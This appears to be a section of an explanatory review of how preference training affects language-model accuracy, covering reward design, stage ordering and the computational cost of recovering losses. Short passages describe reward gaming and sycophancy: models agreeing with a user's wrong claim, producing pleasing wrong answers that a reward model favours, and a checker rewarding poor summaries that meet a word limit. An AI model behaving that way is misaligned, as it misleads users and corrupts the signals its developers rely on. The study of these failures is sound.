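Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, compared checkable and preference rewards in a controlled experiment. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with the same algorithm, each on 5,000 prompts from mathematics, a wider range of academic subjects, or ordinary chat. The reward came either from a program or model that checked the final answer, or from a reward model that never saw a correct answer. The table shows some of the results, in percent. The last two columns are win rates judged by another language model.

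| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| SFT on chat | 46.2 | 64.6 | 2.6 | 12.6 |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Half checked mathematics, half chat with reward model | 81.0 | 81.7 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
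| Checked mathematics, then chat with reward model | 83.2 | 84.8 | 48.8 | 80.3 |

Training on chat prompts with a reward model raised mathematics scores about as much as training on mathematics problems with checked answers. Better formatting explains little of this gain. On MATH500, the share of answers with faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% to 20.0%, while the share with only a formatting error fell from 1.8% to 0.8%. Training on only 1,000 chat prompts raised the score to 76.4%. So few prompts can't have taught the model much mathematics, which supports the view that preference training brings out ability the model already has.

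The sharp drop after supervised fine-tuning on chat data suggests that training a model to imitate other models' answers can hurt accuracy more than rewarding its own answers does. Shi and colleagues saw similar damage when they trained assistants on old ChatGPT replies.

Whether the table shows a trade-off depends on how helpfulness is measured. The model trained on chat alone was the most helpful on AlpacaEval, while the two-stage model was the best at mathematics, so there is a trade-off between the two. On Arena-Hard, the two-stage model was also slightly ahead on helpfulness, so there is no trade-off. However, its 4-point lead on MATH500 is only 1.6 standard errors, and it received twice as much training.

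Yin and colleagues found the same overall pattern with an 8-billion-parameter model, but they tested accuracy only in mathematics, science and code. They did not test whether the model recalled facts, repeated common misconceptions or accepted a user's wrong claim, and other studies found some of the clearest losses on such tests. Their results show that preference training needn't harm reasoning, but it could still make a model less accurate in other ways.

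*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports similar results for stronger models made by NVIDIA. It gives scores before and after an RLHF stage for three models with 8 or 14 billion parameters. In one of the 8-billion-parameter models, RLHF raised the score on GPQA from 64.2% to 67.3% and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 59.6% to 70.3%, although the RLHF prompts included no mathematics or competitive programming. NVIDIA attributes the gains partly to less repetition and wordiness, which lets the model finish its reasoning within the length limit.

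The same stage cut that model's IFEval score from 66.3% to 45.5%, and the other two models lost 14 and 21 points. NVIDIA thinks the likely causes were that the RLHF prompts resembled those in IFEval and that the reward model favored qualities that can conflict with strict instructions. A later stage with checkable instructions more than made up for the loss, so the drop was avoidable.

Checking instructions alone created a new problem, because a badly written summary could earn full reward as long as it stayed under the word limit. For some of its models, NVIDIA therefore combined the two rewards:

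$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 + \sigma(\hat{r}_i) & \text{if answer } i \text{ follows the instruction,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\hat{r}_i$ is the reward model's score for answer $i$, measured in standard deviations from the average for the same prompt. With a limit of 300 words, a 290-word summary gets a reward of 1.27 if its style scores one standard deviation below average and 1.73 if it scores one above. A 350-word summary gets 0, even if it is excellent.

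The same formula could separate truth from style if the program checked whether the answer was correct instead of counting its words. Correct answers would then always score higher than wrong ones, whatever their style, as the third view requires. But NVIDIA tested the formula only on instructions, and it can't be used for questions whose answers no program can check.

NVIDIA also kept mathematics out of the RLHF stage, because including it had lowered the score on a competition exam by 2%. But Yin and colleagues found that a reward model was nearly as good as a checker for teaching mathematics. The results may differ because Yin and colleagues started with a weak base model, while NVIDIA's models already solved over 70% of the exam's problems. A reward model that recognizes sensible reasoning can improve a weak model, but it may be too unreliable to correct a model that already solves most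 problems.

The best order of stages isn't settled either. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, RLHF came before instruction-following training, and the reverse order worked much worse in one of the models. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used the reverse order successfully, with better data and a different reward model. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) trains on many checkable tasks together to keep any one skill from getting worse, and applies RLHF in a separate stage near the end.

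*Nemotron-Cascade 2* also adds a stage to recover skills lost along the way. Developers pick an earlier version of the model as a teacher for each kind of task. The current model writes an answer, and each token $y_t$ earns

$$a_t = \log \pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(y_t) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{student}}(y_t),$$

with both probabilities calculated from the prompt and the answer so far. The value is positive if the teacher thinks the token more likely than the student does. The teacher for mathematics was the SFT model, because some of the later training can make mathematics worse. One teacher had been through RLHF, and with its help the score on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts rose from 71.5% to 85.5% in 52 steps. Ordinary RLHF reached 80.7% in 160. Unlike averaging, this method can take each skill from the version that was best at it, but developers have to know which skills to protect.

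The evidence on better judges is more indirect, because none of the following work measures how much more accurate a model becomes when better judges supply its rewards. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, style had less effect on the scores of larger reward models, and the largest, with 72 billion parameters, chose the better answer in 95.2% of test pairs, compared with 92.0% for one with 7 billion. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, the reward model reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before it scores them. Leike argues in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that people will need AI help to judge answers to tasks they find hard to evaluate.

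### The price in extra computation

A developer who doesn't prevent a loss can make up for it with extra computation each time someone uses the model. Always writing two answers and keeping the better one doubles the computation, which is a tax of 100% by Leike's measure.

Leike's other example contains a small mistake. If a model writes four answers on 10% of tasks, *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* gives the tax as $4 \times 10\% = 40\%$. But the model would have written one of the four anyway, so the extra computation is $3 \times 10\% = 30\%$. In general, writing $n$ answers on a share $f$ of tasks costs

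$$T = f\,(n-1).$$

Counted the other way, always writing two answers would be a tax of 200%.

For example, suppose that preference training lowers a model's accuracy from 80% to 74%. If its attempts are independent and a perfect checker picks between them, two attempts succeed with probability $1 - 0.26^2$, or about 93%. To return to 80%, the model would need a second attempt on about 31% of questions, chosen at random, so the tax would be about 31% more attempts.

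The amount of computation needed to recover accuracy depends on why it fell. If the model can still give the right answer but does so less often, a few more attempts may be enough. If it has lost the ability, more attempts won't help. If it has learned to give pleasing answers, more attempts help only when something other than the reward model used in training picks the answer, because that reward model may choose a pleasing wrong one. A blended model takes no more computation to run than the original.

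The acceptable tax depends on how the model is used. In a competitive market, Leike thinks even 10% might be too much, because customers can easily switch to another company's model. The limit could be far higher for AI systems that do alignment research. If that research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget without any tax, a 1,000% tax would raise the cost to only 11% of the budget.
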